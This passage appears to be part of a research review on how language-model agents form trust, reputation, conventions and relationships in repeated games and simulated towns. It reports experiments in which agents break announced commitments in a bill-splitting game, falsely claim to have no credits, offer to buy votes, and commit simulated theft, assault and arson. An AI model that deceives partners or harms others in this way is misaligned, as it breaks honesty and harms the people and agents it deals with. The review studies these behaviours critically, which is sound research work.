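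If members can change names freely, one can cheat and come back as a newcomer. The community can prevent this by treating newcomers badly. Established members often cheat them, and the newcomers put up with it until they have a record of their own. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". For example, a new mill might have to deliver before it is paid, while older suppliers are paid in advance. Having to go through this again gives members enough reason to protect the reputation of the names they have.

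Honest newcomers bear the loss. In a large community where mistakes are rare and a fraction α of members leave each period, the average payoff per period falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), a loss of about 5% when α is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick prove that, for α below 0.3, no other equilibrium does appreciably better. If the community instead welcomed newcomers and stopped cooperating altogether after any defection, one accidental defection would end cooperation for everyone.

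Charging a fee for each new name replaces the dues, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out an honest newcomer who is poor. Friedman and Resnick also propose certificates that give each person a single pseudonym per community, which they can never replace. A cryptographic signature lets the issuer confirm that a person has not had one before, without learning which pseudonym that person uses.

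Limiting agents to one name each would achieve little, because an owner can start another agent. The issuer would have to apply the limit to owners instead. Band's handles help with this because they contain the owner's name, provided that owners can't easily open second accounts. Names that are easy to replace probably weaken a cartel less if it retaliates with a general price war, because its members don't need to know who cheated.

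### What the theory leaves open

Retaliation can support many arrangements besides full cooperation. If players are patient enough, then under mild conditions almost any division of the available payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. This is one of a family of results called the folk theorem, because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. James Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) gave an early version for players who discount the future, and Fudenberg and Maskin generalised it in 1986.

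Some of these equilibria are long, stable relationships in which one partner exploits the other. In the bakery's game, suppose the bakery cheats on every second deal and the mill keeps cooperating. The bakery averages 4 per deal and the mill 1.5. The mill still does better than the 1 it would get from permanent mutual defection, so with δ at 0.85 or above, neither side gains by breaking the pattern.

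Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economists cannot use the theory to predict which equilibrium an industry will reach, or whether it will collude at all. The theory also assumes that each player has one continuous history, which language-model agents may not have. If the mill's owner runs five copies of its agent and one of them cheats, the bakery must decide whether to punish the other four. If the owner wipes an agent's memory, a partner that learns of the reset can cheat it safely.

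The theory also treats the players' choices as independent, which may not hold for agents running on the same model. If two copies always made the same choice, they would get 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so a pair that cooperated would do better even in a single deal. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives either agent a reason to cooperate, since neither choice causes the other.

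A researcher could test whether cooperation between two agents comes from shared training or from the threat of retaliation by deleting both agents' notes and telling them that they will never meet again. Only cooperation that comes from shared training should survive.

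## Controlled experiments on trust, reputation and shared conventions

Language models may not pursue their payoffs as consistently as repeated-game theory assumes. Researchers therefore have them play games with fixed rules and vary what an agent remembers, who its partner is or which agents can meet.

### History: experiments on older models

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, paired GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models in two-player games of ten rounds. All five models date from 2023 or earlier. Before each move, the program gave the model the rules and the history of play. In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and the other got nothing.

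One of the partners was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, and rewording the game made little difference. Defecting earned the most points, although it also looks like a grudge. Against a partner that cooperates whatever happens, nine rounds of defection earn 90 points and nine of cooperation earn 72. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance what the partner would do, it defected from the start. But it began to cooperate again when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

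In a second game, the players score only if they choose the same activity, and each has a different favourite. A match on a player's favourite gives that player 10 points, and a match on the other activity gives it 7. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played with a program that alternated between the activities, it kept choosing its own favourite and matched only half the time, so it scored 10 points every two rounds instead of 17. It could, however, correctly predict its partner's next move from the fifth round onwards when asked. Its coordination improved when researchers prompted it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

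*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested reputation instead of retaliation. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played twelve rounds of a donor game in which no two agents met twice. The donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received double that amount. The donor could see what share the recipient had given away in its last turn as donor, what share the receiver of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. After the twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined them for the next generation. Each run lasted ten generations.

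The three models, all from 2024, produced sharply different results. Over five runs each, average final holdings rose across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly with GPT-4o. Two of Claude's five runs failed. In those two, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum level of early generosity, but five runs are too few to determine that level.

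Cooperation also depended on how much of the record of past gifts donors could see. When they saw only the recipient's latest gift, cooperation increased less among Claude agents, and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. A longer record lets a donor judge whether a recipient had been stingy to an agent that deserved it, although it may help simply by showing how generous the group is. In another version, donors could give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of a recipient's. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and ended up with more resources than they did without the option, while Gemini agents did it in 14.29% and ended up with fewer.

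Claude's donations may have risen simply because the model tends to write a slightly more generous strategy whenever it revises someone else's. This would happen even if generosity gave no advantage. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different game by adding a neutral condition without selection, which shows how far strategies drift on their own.

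In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, agents running GPT-3.5, an older model, cooperated about half the time whether they had two, four or six neighbours, even when cooperation was highly rewarding.

### How a naming convention forms

Agents sometimes need to agree on something in which neither has a stake, such as what to call a grade of flour. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a group arrives at a shared name when nobody is in charge. Their standard group had 24 agents, all on the same model, and a list of ten letters to serve as names. One round goes like this:

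1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. It gives each model the rules, the letters in shuffled order and a record of that agent's last five meetings. The record says what both sides chose and whether they matched, but not who the partner was.
3. Each model picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both records, and the oldest entry drops out once a record is full.

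At first most pairs fail, because two random picks from ten letters match only one time in ten. But agents tend to keep a letter that has worked. In a two-letter version of the game, agents on Llama 3.1 kept a letter that had just succeeded 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. A letter with a small lead therefore succeeds more often, so more agents adopt it, until the whole group uses it. The prompts never mentioned a group, so no agent was aiming for group-wide agreement.

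Ashery and colleagues found that agents settled on a single convention with all four models tested: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model except Llama 2, this happened by population round 15, a measure of time adjusted for group size. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Which letter wins depends partly on the model. Choosing between only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. By their third meeting, they picked it 56.3% of the time. This was because the model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After two failed meetings in one order, it picked M 85% of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped, it picked Q only 45% of the time. A test of single agents without a history would have missed this bias.

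Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention holds by filling every agent's record with one letter, then adding a committed minority of agents that always use the other letter. Each meeting with a committed agent adds a failure to an ordinary agent's record. If committed agents are rare, successful meetings with others push that failure out of the record before it has much effect. If they are common enough, ordinary agents start switching, the new letter begins to succeed between them as well, and the whole group changes over.

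The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. Experiments with people had suggested about 25%. Because the range is so wide, a threshold measured on one model is a poor guide to the threshold for another. Overturning the letter that a model favoured took more committed agents than overturning the other letter, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter with no committed agents.

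Agents can also reach agreement without memory or reward. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. One at a time, agents saw which of two meaningless options each of the others had chosen, then chose again. Most models tended to choose the majority option. This tendency was strong enough to bring about 30 agents to agreement with Llama 3 70B, about 80 with GPT-4o, and at least 1,000, the largest group tested, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents that all do the same thing may therefore have no history together.

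De Marzo warns that agents which behave well individually could drift into harmful collective states through conformity alone. That may be right, but none of the options his agents could choose was harmful, so the experiment didn't test whether they would follow a majority into something their training discourages.

### When groups agree, split or stall

Any two agents could meet in the groups that Ashery and colleagues studied. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, restricted each agent to three fixed neighbours. They ran the naming game with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on eight networks, with a memory of two, five or ten meetings. They ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 meetings each.

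Four of the networks are decentralised, meaning that any agent can reach any other in a few steps. The four that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call centralised have tighter clusters or depend on a few agents to connect separate parts. The table shows the shortest and longest memories. A group has "settled" when the number of letters in use stops falling, even if several remain.

| Network | Meetings remembered | Matches near the end | Meetings until settled |
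|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Decentralised groups with short memories come closest to full agreement. Centralised groups with long memories quickly split into clusters that each fix on their own letter, so neighbours usually match but the whole group never agrees. Centralised groups with short memories take the longest to settle. Decentralised groups with long memories are also slow, and still fail in about 15% of meetings at the end.

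More memory hurts because of how the agents use it. Their choices fit a rule called fictitious play, in which a player expects partners to go on choosing each letter as often as they did in its record. If a share b of the remembered partners chose a letter, the expected score from choosing it is

100b − 50(1 − b)

Suppose an agent's partners chose the letter P in seven meetings and then Q in the latest three. With a memory of ten meetings, the agent expects a score of 55 for P and −5 for Q, so it stays with P even though its partners have dropped it. With a memory of two, it remembers only Q, which now has an expected score of 100.

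In all eight networks, agents that connect different clusters match less often than the others because their neighbours use different letters. The design makes this worse because the records don't name partners, so a connecting agent can't learn to use P with one neighbour and Q with another. It probably could if it had a separate interaction history for each neighbour.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also took 240 decisions from the runs and gave the same histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%. The researchers did not rerun the full game with either model, and small differences can grow over hundreds of meetings, as the bias towards M did.

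### Announcements, actions and trust scores

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the chance to announce one thing and do another, which is impossible in the naming game. Five agents play ten rounds. In each round, every agent writes a private plan with the action it intends and what it will announce. The agents then make their announcements in turn, and each acts after seeing all of them. Afterwards, every agent gives each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short comment, and the program puts these into the agent's next planning prompt. The models, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, were newer than those in the naming games. Each model played six games, with 20 trials per condition.

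In one game, five diners split the bill equally. Everyone gets 3 points if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. But a diner who switches to the expensive meal always gains 3.8 points, because the others pay most of the extra cost.

In this game GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements, nearly always as they had privately planned. They announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and got 2 points each. Llama 4 agents broke 98.4% of theirs, but they announced expensive meals, ordered cheap ones and got almost 3 points each. A high rate of broken announcements therefore doesn't by itself mean that agents are exploiting one another. The rate also depends heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke no announcements when the reward depended on the least effort anyone made, but it broke 61.9% when one agent had to give up some of its own reward to save the whole group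 from a loss.

Some agents became more honest as they played. All the Claude agents broke their announcements in the first round of the diners' game, but only 6% did in the second and between 12% and 28% did in later rounds. Their average trust scores rose from 1.00 to 2.92. Shi and colleagues ran no version without remembered scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores made the agents more honest. GPT-5.2 agents kept the same kind of record in the same game and still broke 90% to 100% of their announcements.

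When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced cheap meals, but the others then ordered expensive ones. The gap in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, even though the Llama agent saw every result. When one Claude agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, every agent ordered the expensive meal in every round. They soon announced only expensive meals, and their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0. The higher scores reflected accurate announcements, but no agent was better off.

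The private plans are text a model wrote, and they may not reflect what produced its choice. The prompt also instructed the agents to maximise their own outcome and included separate questions about what they would do and what they would announce, which may have hinted that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues warn against using their figures as estimates of deception in deployed systems.

### Trust in similar partners

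People tend to trust those who share their values, which contributes to homophily. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro, 2025) tested for the same tendency in pairs of agents. The researchers instructed each agent to hold one basic value, such as tradition or hedonism. The two agents talked once, about hobbies or about a joint decision on housing, and then rated each other on a questionnaire.

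After the housing conversations in English, agents with identical values gave each other an average trust score of 4.52, and agents with very different values gave 2.06. Scores for individual pairings ranged from 1 to 5. The difference was smaller in Japanese (4.15 against 3.43) and smaller still in the Japanese conversations about hobbies (3.87 against 3.39). In those hobby conversations, agents with very different values trusted each other slightly more than agents with moderately different values did.

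These scores are weak evidence about relationships because the answers had no consequences, and a model can fill in the questionnaire using what it has learned from human writing about how a traditionalist regards a pleasure-seeker. Sakamoto and colleagues also used only Gemini for the conversations, because it adopted assigned values more readily than Claude or GPT in a preliminary test. The effect could well be weaker in a model that is harder to steer.

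### Does an agent favour a partner it remembers?

None of the experiments so far compares how two otherwise identical agents treat a peer when only one of them has a record of that peer. The naming games hide who the partner was, the donor game never pairs two agents twice, and all the agents in the diners' game get trust scores.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiate over one project after another. Each project has five issues, and a deal needs four of the five votes. One agent secretly wants the talks to fail. Transcripts don't carry over between projects, so in the basic version the agents start afresh every time. In the other version, each agent keeps a private trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent. It sees its scores for all the others when it proposes a deal, and its score for the proposer when it votes.

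Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the scores. One, the beta reputation system, counts good and bad acts. Apart from adjustments for old evidence and for the length of each negotiation, p good acts and n bad ones give

trust = (p + 1)/(p + n + 2)

An unknown partner thus starts at 0.5, and one with three good acts and one bad one has 0.67.

The models were small or fast versions from recent families, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Agents with trust scores identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, but they reached significantly more agreements than agents without scores only when their instructions also explained how to use the scores. With that explanation, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose by up to 23 percentage points. Similarly, GPT-4 could predict its turn-taking partner's next move but did not act on the prediction.

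Sarker and colleagues call the unused value the trust–agreement gap. It is the agreement rate a model could reach with the same scores under the best possible instructions, minus the rate it does reach. Nobody can try every instruction, so experiments give only a minimum estimate of the gap. If one piece of guidance lifts agreement from 50% to 65%, the gap was at least 15 points.

More agreement isn't always better. GPT-5.4 Mini, run without its reasoning mode and without trust scores, agreed in 99.5% of negotiations, but often because an agent accepted a deal that was worse for it than no deal. Agreement is also a result for the whole group, so it doesn't show whether an agent rewarded a partner that had treated it well. The version with trust adds a number and a mention of trust to the prompt, and either could change an agent's behaviour even if it remembered nothing about a particular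 peer.

A stricter experiment would give the agent a plain record of how one peer had behaved and, in half the runs, put another peer's name on the same record. Researchers would then count how often the agent gives up something of its own for the named peer. If it does so more often for whichever peer the record names, the memory is responsible.

### What a payoff table cannot show

In all the games with payoffs, the researchers decided what the agents could do and what each outcome was worth. This lets Shi and colleagues count lies, because an agent announces "cheap" or "expensive" and then picks one of the same two words, and a program can check whether they match. In free conversation, a mill's agent might promise to "see what we can do about Thursday", and no delivery date would clearly break that promise.

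The program also chooses the partners. The Llama agent that lost out among the Claude agents had to play with them for ten rounds, whereas a bakery's agent could leave its mill and look for another. A game with assigned partners can't show which agents would seek each other out, or how long they would keep talking by choice.

Conversation can also change the game. Two agents with different favourite activities could agree to take turns, or one could get its first choice today by promising the other a favour next week. The payoff table has no entry for that favour, or for a joke or a piece of gossip, so it can't be used to explain why two agents would stay in touch when there is nothing to win.

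Free conversation has the opposite weakness, because agents can exchange friendly messages for hours without giving anything up, so an observer can't tell whether either would sacrifice anything for the other. In a game, the agent has to choose between options with known payoffs, so the researcher knows what it gave up.

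## Free conversations and simulated towns

Researchers who study free conversation need measures of a relationship that don't rely on payoffs. Some interview the agents, some have a second model rate the transcripts, and some count the labels that agents give one another.

### Two copies of a model with no task

In the simplest free conversations, two agents talk without an assigned task. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model, describes such conversations between two copies of the model. Researchers told the copies little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations were on themes of cosmic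 unity, sometimes in Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 conversations of 30 turns each, about 96 times on average.

Anthropic calls this end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from different starting points. Even in automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached this state within 50 turns.

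Anthropic did not intentionally train the model to do this, and the cause is uncertain. The drift may come from a small bias that grows. If a model's replies are slightly warmer and more philosophical than the messages it receives, its copy gets a warmer message than a person would have sent, and replies more warmly still. The preference for the letter M in the naming game grew in a similar way. The model may instead be continuing a familiar kind of story, since human writing has many scenes in which machines wonder whether they are conscious. Some readers take the transcripts as a sign of what the model enjoys or feels. We can't tell from the transcripts whether they are right, because the other two explanations would produce the same words. Pairing Claude with a different model would help test the first explanation. If the drift comes from two copies amplifying each other's bias, it should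 slow down or change direction in a mixed pair.

Two hundred conversations are more than an anecdote. The prompts were too short to determine the result, although training had already given the model a character. But neither copy keeps a record of the other, so no relationship can develop between them.

### Pairs that meet forty times

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) gives pairs of agents a shared past by having them play the same two characters through 40 episodes in a row. Each episode is a conversation in a new setting, and each character has a private goal. One friend might want to watch a comedy while the other wants a thriller, or one might need to borrow money. The researchers decide beforehand whether the characters are strangers, friends, partners or family, and choose scenarios to match.

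GPT-4 rated each character from 0 to 10 on how far it achieved its goal, and from 0 to 10 on how believable it was. In later episodes GPT-4 overlooked obvious faults, so Goel and Zhu added a checklist of eight, such as repeating a sentence or taking on the other character's personality. Each fault costs five points:

believability = max(first rating − 5 × number of faults, 0)

Two faults therefore reduce any score to zero. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on 78% to 90% of checklist judgements, depending on the fault.

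The agents first received the full record of every earlier episode. All three models tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1) did worse on both measures as the record grew, GPT-4o most of all. They confused the present conversation with earlier ones, pursued old goals, and sometimes took the other character's identity as their own. They also kept chatting after both had what they wanted, repeating how much they looked forward to the plan. The Claude copies may have drifted partly for the same reason, since a conversation without a goal has no obvious place to stop.

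Goel and Zhu then replaced each old episode with a summary of 200 to 300 words, which covered what had happened, which negotiating tactics the characters had used, and what was new about the other character. With these summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini scored almost perfectly throughout, and Llama's scores declined more slowly. Summaries of 50 words led to worse scores than summaries of 300 words, and summaries of 1,000 words led to even worse scores.

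Near-perfect scores were weak evidence of memory, however, because an agent could handle most of the scenarios without knowing the past. The researchers therefore wrote five scenarios that depended on earlier episodes, and the goal scores dropped as soon as these began. GPT-4o averaged 6.9 with its summaries and 5.9 with no memory. The other models with summaries scored between 6.6 and 6.8. People who played one of the characters kept their high scores. In one scenario, a person needed the answer to a quiz question from a friend on the opposing team. The person reminded the friend of having helped with an earlier quiz, and the friend gave the answer.

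The models also had summaries of earlier episodes but made less use of them. Similarly, Sarker and colleagues' negotiating agents gained little from trust scores without instructions. Goel and Zhu tested only models from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

The characters and their friendship are the same whether GPT-4o has memory or not, so they can't explain the one-point difference between the two versions. This partly answers the worry that the personas determine the result. But the study can't show how a friendship forms, because the researchers assign it at the start. GPT-4 rated how much each conversation improved or damaged the relationship, from −5 to 5. Those ratings changed little over the chain, so later meetings apparently affected the relationship about as much as earlier ones.

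### Smallville

In larger simulated societies, agents find their own conversation partners. Park and colleagues built the best-known one in 2023 to test their memory system. Twenty-five agents, all running on GPT-3.5, spent two game days in Smallville, a simulated town with houses, shops, a college and a café.

Critics can object that a single run of any such town is an anecdote, and that the personas already contain the result. In Smallville, a one-paragraph description gave each agent its first memories, including its relationships. John Lin's described him as a pharmacist who loved his family, thought his neighbour Sam Moore was kind, and liked to discuss politics with his colleague Tom.

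Park and colleagues measured relationships by interview. At the start and again at the end, they asked every agent whether it knew of each of the others. If both agents in a pair said yes, the researchers counted a tie, after checking the agents' memories for invented acquaintances. With V agents and E ties, the density of the network is

density = 2E/(V(V − 1))

The share of all possible pairs of agents that knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 pairs to about 222. The first 50 must have come from the personas, because no agents had met yet. The personas didn't list the other 172 or so, but they gave the agents their homes, jobs and habits, which largely determined who ran into whom.

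Knowing of somebody is also weak evidence of a relationship. The meetings between Sam Moore and Latoya Williams are better evidence. They met by chance in the park and introduced themselves, and Latoya mentioned a photography project. The next time they met, Sam remembered the project and asked how it was going.

How an agent processes its memories also affects whom it prefers. The student Klaus was asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. When he had only raw observations to go on, he chose his dormitory neighbour Wolfgang, whom he saw most often, though usually in passing. When he also had reflections, he chose Maria, because he had concluded that they shared an interest in research. An interview can reveal such a preference, but Klaus's answer had no consequences for him.

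The agents also passed on news. At the start only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and by the end eight agents did. Isabella Rodriguez, who ran the café, started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party. Twelve others heard about it and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plans to go. The agents' memories were sometimes inconsistent. Tom remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but wasn't sure there was a party.

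The researchers had planted two parts of this story, Isabella's plan and Maria's crush on Klaus. The agents invited guests and decorated on their own, and Maria asked Klaus to come with her.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) partly checks whether the party was a fluke. It used a newer model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to estimate how likely an agent was to pass on the invitation and to attend, then simulated the spread through a network of 25 acquaintances. When each agent knew about six others, the news reached 11.4 agents on average and 4.5 attended, compared with 13 (including Isabella) and 5 in the original. The original numbers are therefore plausible for a town of this kind.

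The researchers didn't have Smallville's real network, so they had to assume one, and the match depends on that choice. The invitation reached about 7 agents when each had four acquaintances, about 19 when each had ten, and all 25 when every informed agent could talk to everyone. Smallville's density figures imply about four acquaintances per agent at the start and 18 at the end, so assuming six is reasonable, but it is still a guess.

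In Smallville, the surrounding program also influences who speaks to whom. *Infected Smallville* (2025), which reused the town to study how agents socialise under the threat of disease, changed how agents decide whether to start a conversation because the original method often left out critical information and produced inaccuracies. Some of the friendships in a simulated town may therefore depend as much on this code as on the agents' memories.

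### Project Sid

*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report by the company Altera, put agents in Minecraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and build things. In its main study of relationships, 50 agents with different personalities could talk to whomever they liked for more than four hours, or 12 days of game time.

Altera measured relationships from the agents' own notes. Each agent kept a written summary of every other agent it dealt with, and a language model rated the feeling in each summary from 0 for hate to 10 for love. The same model judged how likeable each agent's written personality was. For the 31 agents about whom at least five others had formed a view, the correlation between likeability and the others' feelings was 0.81.

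Altera presents this as evidence that agents perceive one another accurately, but it also shows how much the personas shaped the result. The squared correlation implies that roughly 65% of the variation in how much others liked an agent is associated with the traits it was given at the start. The true influence could be smaller, because one model judged both the traits and the summaries and may only have matched similar wording. Some results follow less directly from the personas, such as one agent liking another that did not like it back.

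Altera also removed the social module, the part of the program that helps an agent interpret how others feel. The correlation fell only to 0.62, but likeability affected ratings less than half as much. One extra point of written likeability raised the others' ratings by 0.16 points without the module, compared with 0.37 with it. Agents without the module could still tell pleasant partners from unpleasant ones, but their opinions stayed closer to neutral. The relationship map comes from one 50-agent simulation, so the figures don't show how much another run would differ.

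A smaller experiment tested whether such opinions affect behavior. Altera put a chef with a limited supply of food among four hungry characters who showed him different degrees of affection or hostility. Over six runs, he gave more food to the characters he believed valued him most. This comes closer than an interview to showing a relationship, because giving food to one character left less for the others, but the researchers had decided who would be friendly to him.

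In another experiment, thirty agents had identical personalities, shared one goal for their village, and received summaries of what the others were doing. In each of three runs, they took on different roles, including farmer, guard and miner, and mostly kept them. Without the social module, the roles were more alike and did not last. Since every agent started with the same description, the differences must have come from what happened in the village. This is evidence of coordination, but the researchers did not measure whether any two agents became close.

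Altera also points to a fault that could damage relationships between agents. If separate parts of a program control speech and action, an agent can promise a partner a pickaxe and then wander off to explore, without ever having planned to deceive it. Altera's design reduces the problem by sending the same decision to both parts. A reputation system that counts broken promises would punish agents for this fault just as it would for dishonesty.

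The largest simulation had 500 agents in and around six towns, and Altera analysed a single run. Twenty of the agents were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, and were instructed to convert others. The number of converts was still rising after two hours. But Altera counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, which would include an agent that used the word to turn a priest down. Agents also remained converts once counted, so the number could never fall. The priests' vocabulary spread, but the run is weak evidence that beliefs or friendships did.

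### Emergence World

Agents in *Emergence World* label their own relationships. An agent can mark another as a collaborator, rival, best friend or one of 17 other types. The label appears in the agent's input on later turns, along with a level of trust, a short reason and the number of times the two have interacted. A label such as "rival" may therefore prolong a quarrel.

The researchers set up five worlds to run for 15 days, each with ten agents in the same ten roles. Four worlds ran on a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. All the agents began with neutral relationships and no memories of events. The table leaves out the Grok 4.1 Fast world, where all the agents died within four days.

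| World | Agents alive at the end | Labelled pairs, out of 90 | Types of label used, out of 20 | Diversity of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 43 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Mixed | 3 | 34 | 12 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

There are 90 possible pairs because the count treats A's label for B separately from B's label for A. The last column is Simpson's index,

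D = 1 − Σp²

where p is the share of labels of each type. It gives the chance that two labels drawn at random, with replacement, are of different types.

The Gemini world had the most labelled pairs, but its agents also regularly committed assault, theft and arson, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean a friendly society. The agents talked a great deal and kept up elaborate shared stories with no basis in the world's records, which resembles the drift in conversations between two copies of Claude. The count also includes every label an agent ever assigned, including those for old quarrels and for agents that have since died. The researchers don't report whether agents treated those they had labelled as friends any better than others.

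The personas in these worlds encourage conflict. The "conflict mediator", Anchor, is told to "manufacture productive conflict", and the resource strategist, Flora, may "destabilize rivals". The general instructions list punching among the ways to gain influence, but also class violence as a crime. These instructions alone cannot explain the outcomes, because the Claude agents had the same roles and committed no assaults, thefts or arson. The researchers ran each world several times and found the same general pattern, which supports the broad contrasts. But they published figures from only one run per world, so small differences, such as 34 labelled pairs against 32, could be chance.

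Logs of every action make it possible to check what agents told one another. In 18 confirmed cases in the peaceful Claude world, an agent begged for credits, the world's currency, by claiming to have none when its account held some. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but the records confirm only two such deals across all five worlds, and in one of them the recipient publicly refused the payment and returned it. Counting offers in the transcripts would have greatly overstated how much the agents colluded.

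An agent's neighbours may also change its behaviour. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world but only 0.4% in the mixed one. The researchers suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. They may be right, but Grok agents also had different roles in the two worlds. Anchor and Flora were part of the violence from the first day in the Grok world, while both ran on Gemini in the mixed world. Roles or circumstances clearly mattered in the mixed world, because Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of her actions and Anchor in 0.6%, although they used the same model.

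The clearest case of one agent responding to its history with another comes from the mixed world. Kade, a risk researcher running on Claude, had broken no rules until the tenth day. By then Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade confronted Flora, listed the fires, and stole credits from her on two occasions. These thefts were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions. They look like revenge, but Kade's role, which called for taking risks that others avoid, could also explain them. Nobody reran that day with the fires deleted from Kade's memory to test this.

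## Which relationships form again when one society is run ten times

In a single run of a simulated town, two agents may become close because they suit each other or because one happened to post at the right moment. To distinguish between these causes, Alisch and colleagues started the same society ten times from identical conditions and recorded which pairs stayed in touch.

### Fifty agents without a task

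The society has 50 agents, all running on Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba. Each agent has a fixed persona from a bank of invented Americans and an initially empty memory that it fills itself. The agents can use a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The program wakes an agent when a notification arrives or after 30 minutes without activity. The agent may then read, reply, post, write to its memory or do nothing.

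The agents have no assigned goals. In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) also let ties form through posts and messages, but they reward agents for behaviour such as social interaction. The reward for social interaction rises with the number of direct exchanges an agent sends and receives, so some of those ties may exist because agents were rewarded for contact.

The ten runs differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, which also changes when agents act. The comparison of pairs covers 56 simulated hours that all the runs share. Two agents count as in contact during an hour if either one messages, mentions or reads the other. A pair in contact for seven hours in a row counts as a sustained dyad, even if in some of those hours one agent only read the other's public posts. Private messages were more mutual, and recipients returned 82% of those ties.

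### How long contact lasts

Almost every agent is in contact with others in the first hours, but most pairs soon lose contact. In an average hour, a pair that has been in contact for less than seven hours has a 56.5% chance of falling silent and a 4.2% chance of becoming a sustained dyad. A silent pair has a 1.4% chance of resuming contact, and a sustained dyad has an 81.4% chance of staying in contact.

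These figures give expected durations if the process is memoryless, meaning a pair's chance of leaving a state is the same every hour, however long the pair has been in it. If that chance is p, the average stay is 1/p hours.

| State of the pair | Chance of leaving per hour | Expected stay |
|---|---|---|
| In contact, under seven hours | 0.565 + 0.042 = 0.607 | 1.6 hours |
| Silent | 0.014 | 71 hours |
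| Sustained dyad | 1 − 0.814 = 0.186 | 5.4 hours |

On the same assumption, a pair that stops talking halfway through the 56 hours has about a one-in-three chance of resuming before the end. A sustained dyad's 5.4 hours are counted from its seventh hour of contact, so the whole streak lasts about 11 hours. The 5.4 figure may be too low, because Alisch and colleagues also estimate that pairs past the seventh hour have a probability near 0.9 of continuing each hour, which would make the expected figure ten hours.

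The assumption fails for new pairs, whose chance of continuing rises with each hour of contact before it levels off. If every new pair had the same 43.5% chance of continuing each hour, only 0.7% (0.435⁶) would get from their first hour to their seventh. The transition figures imply that about 7% do (0.042/0.607), ten times as many.

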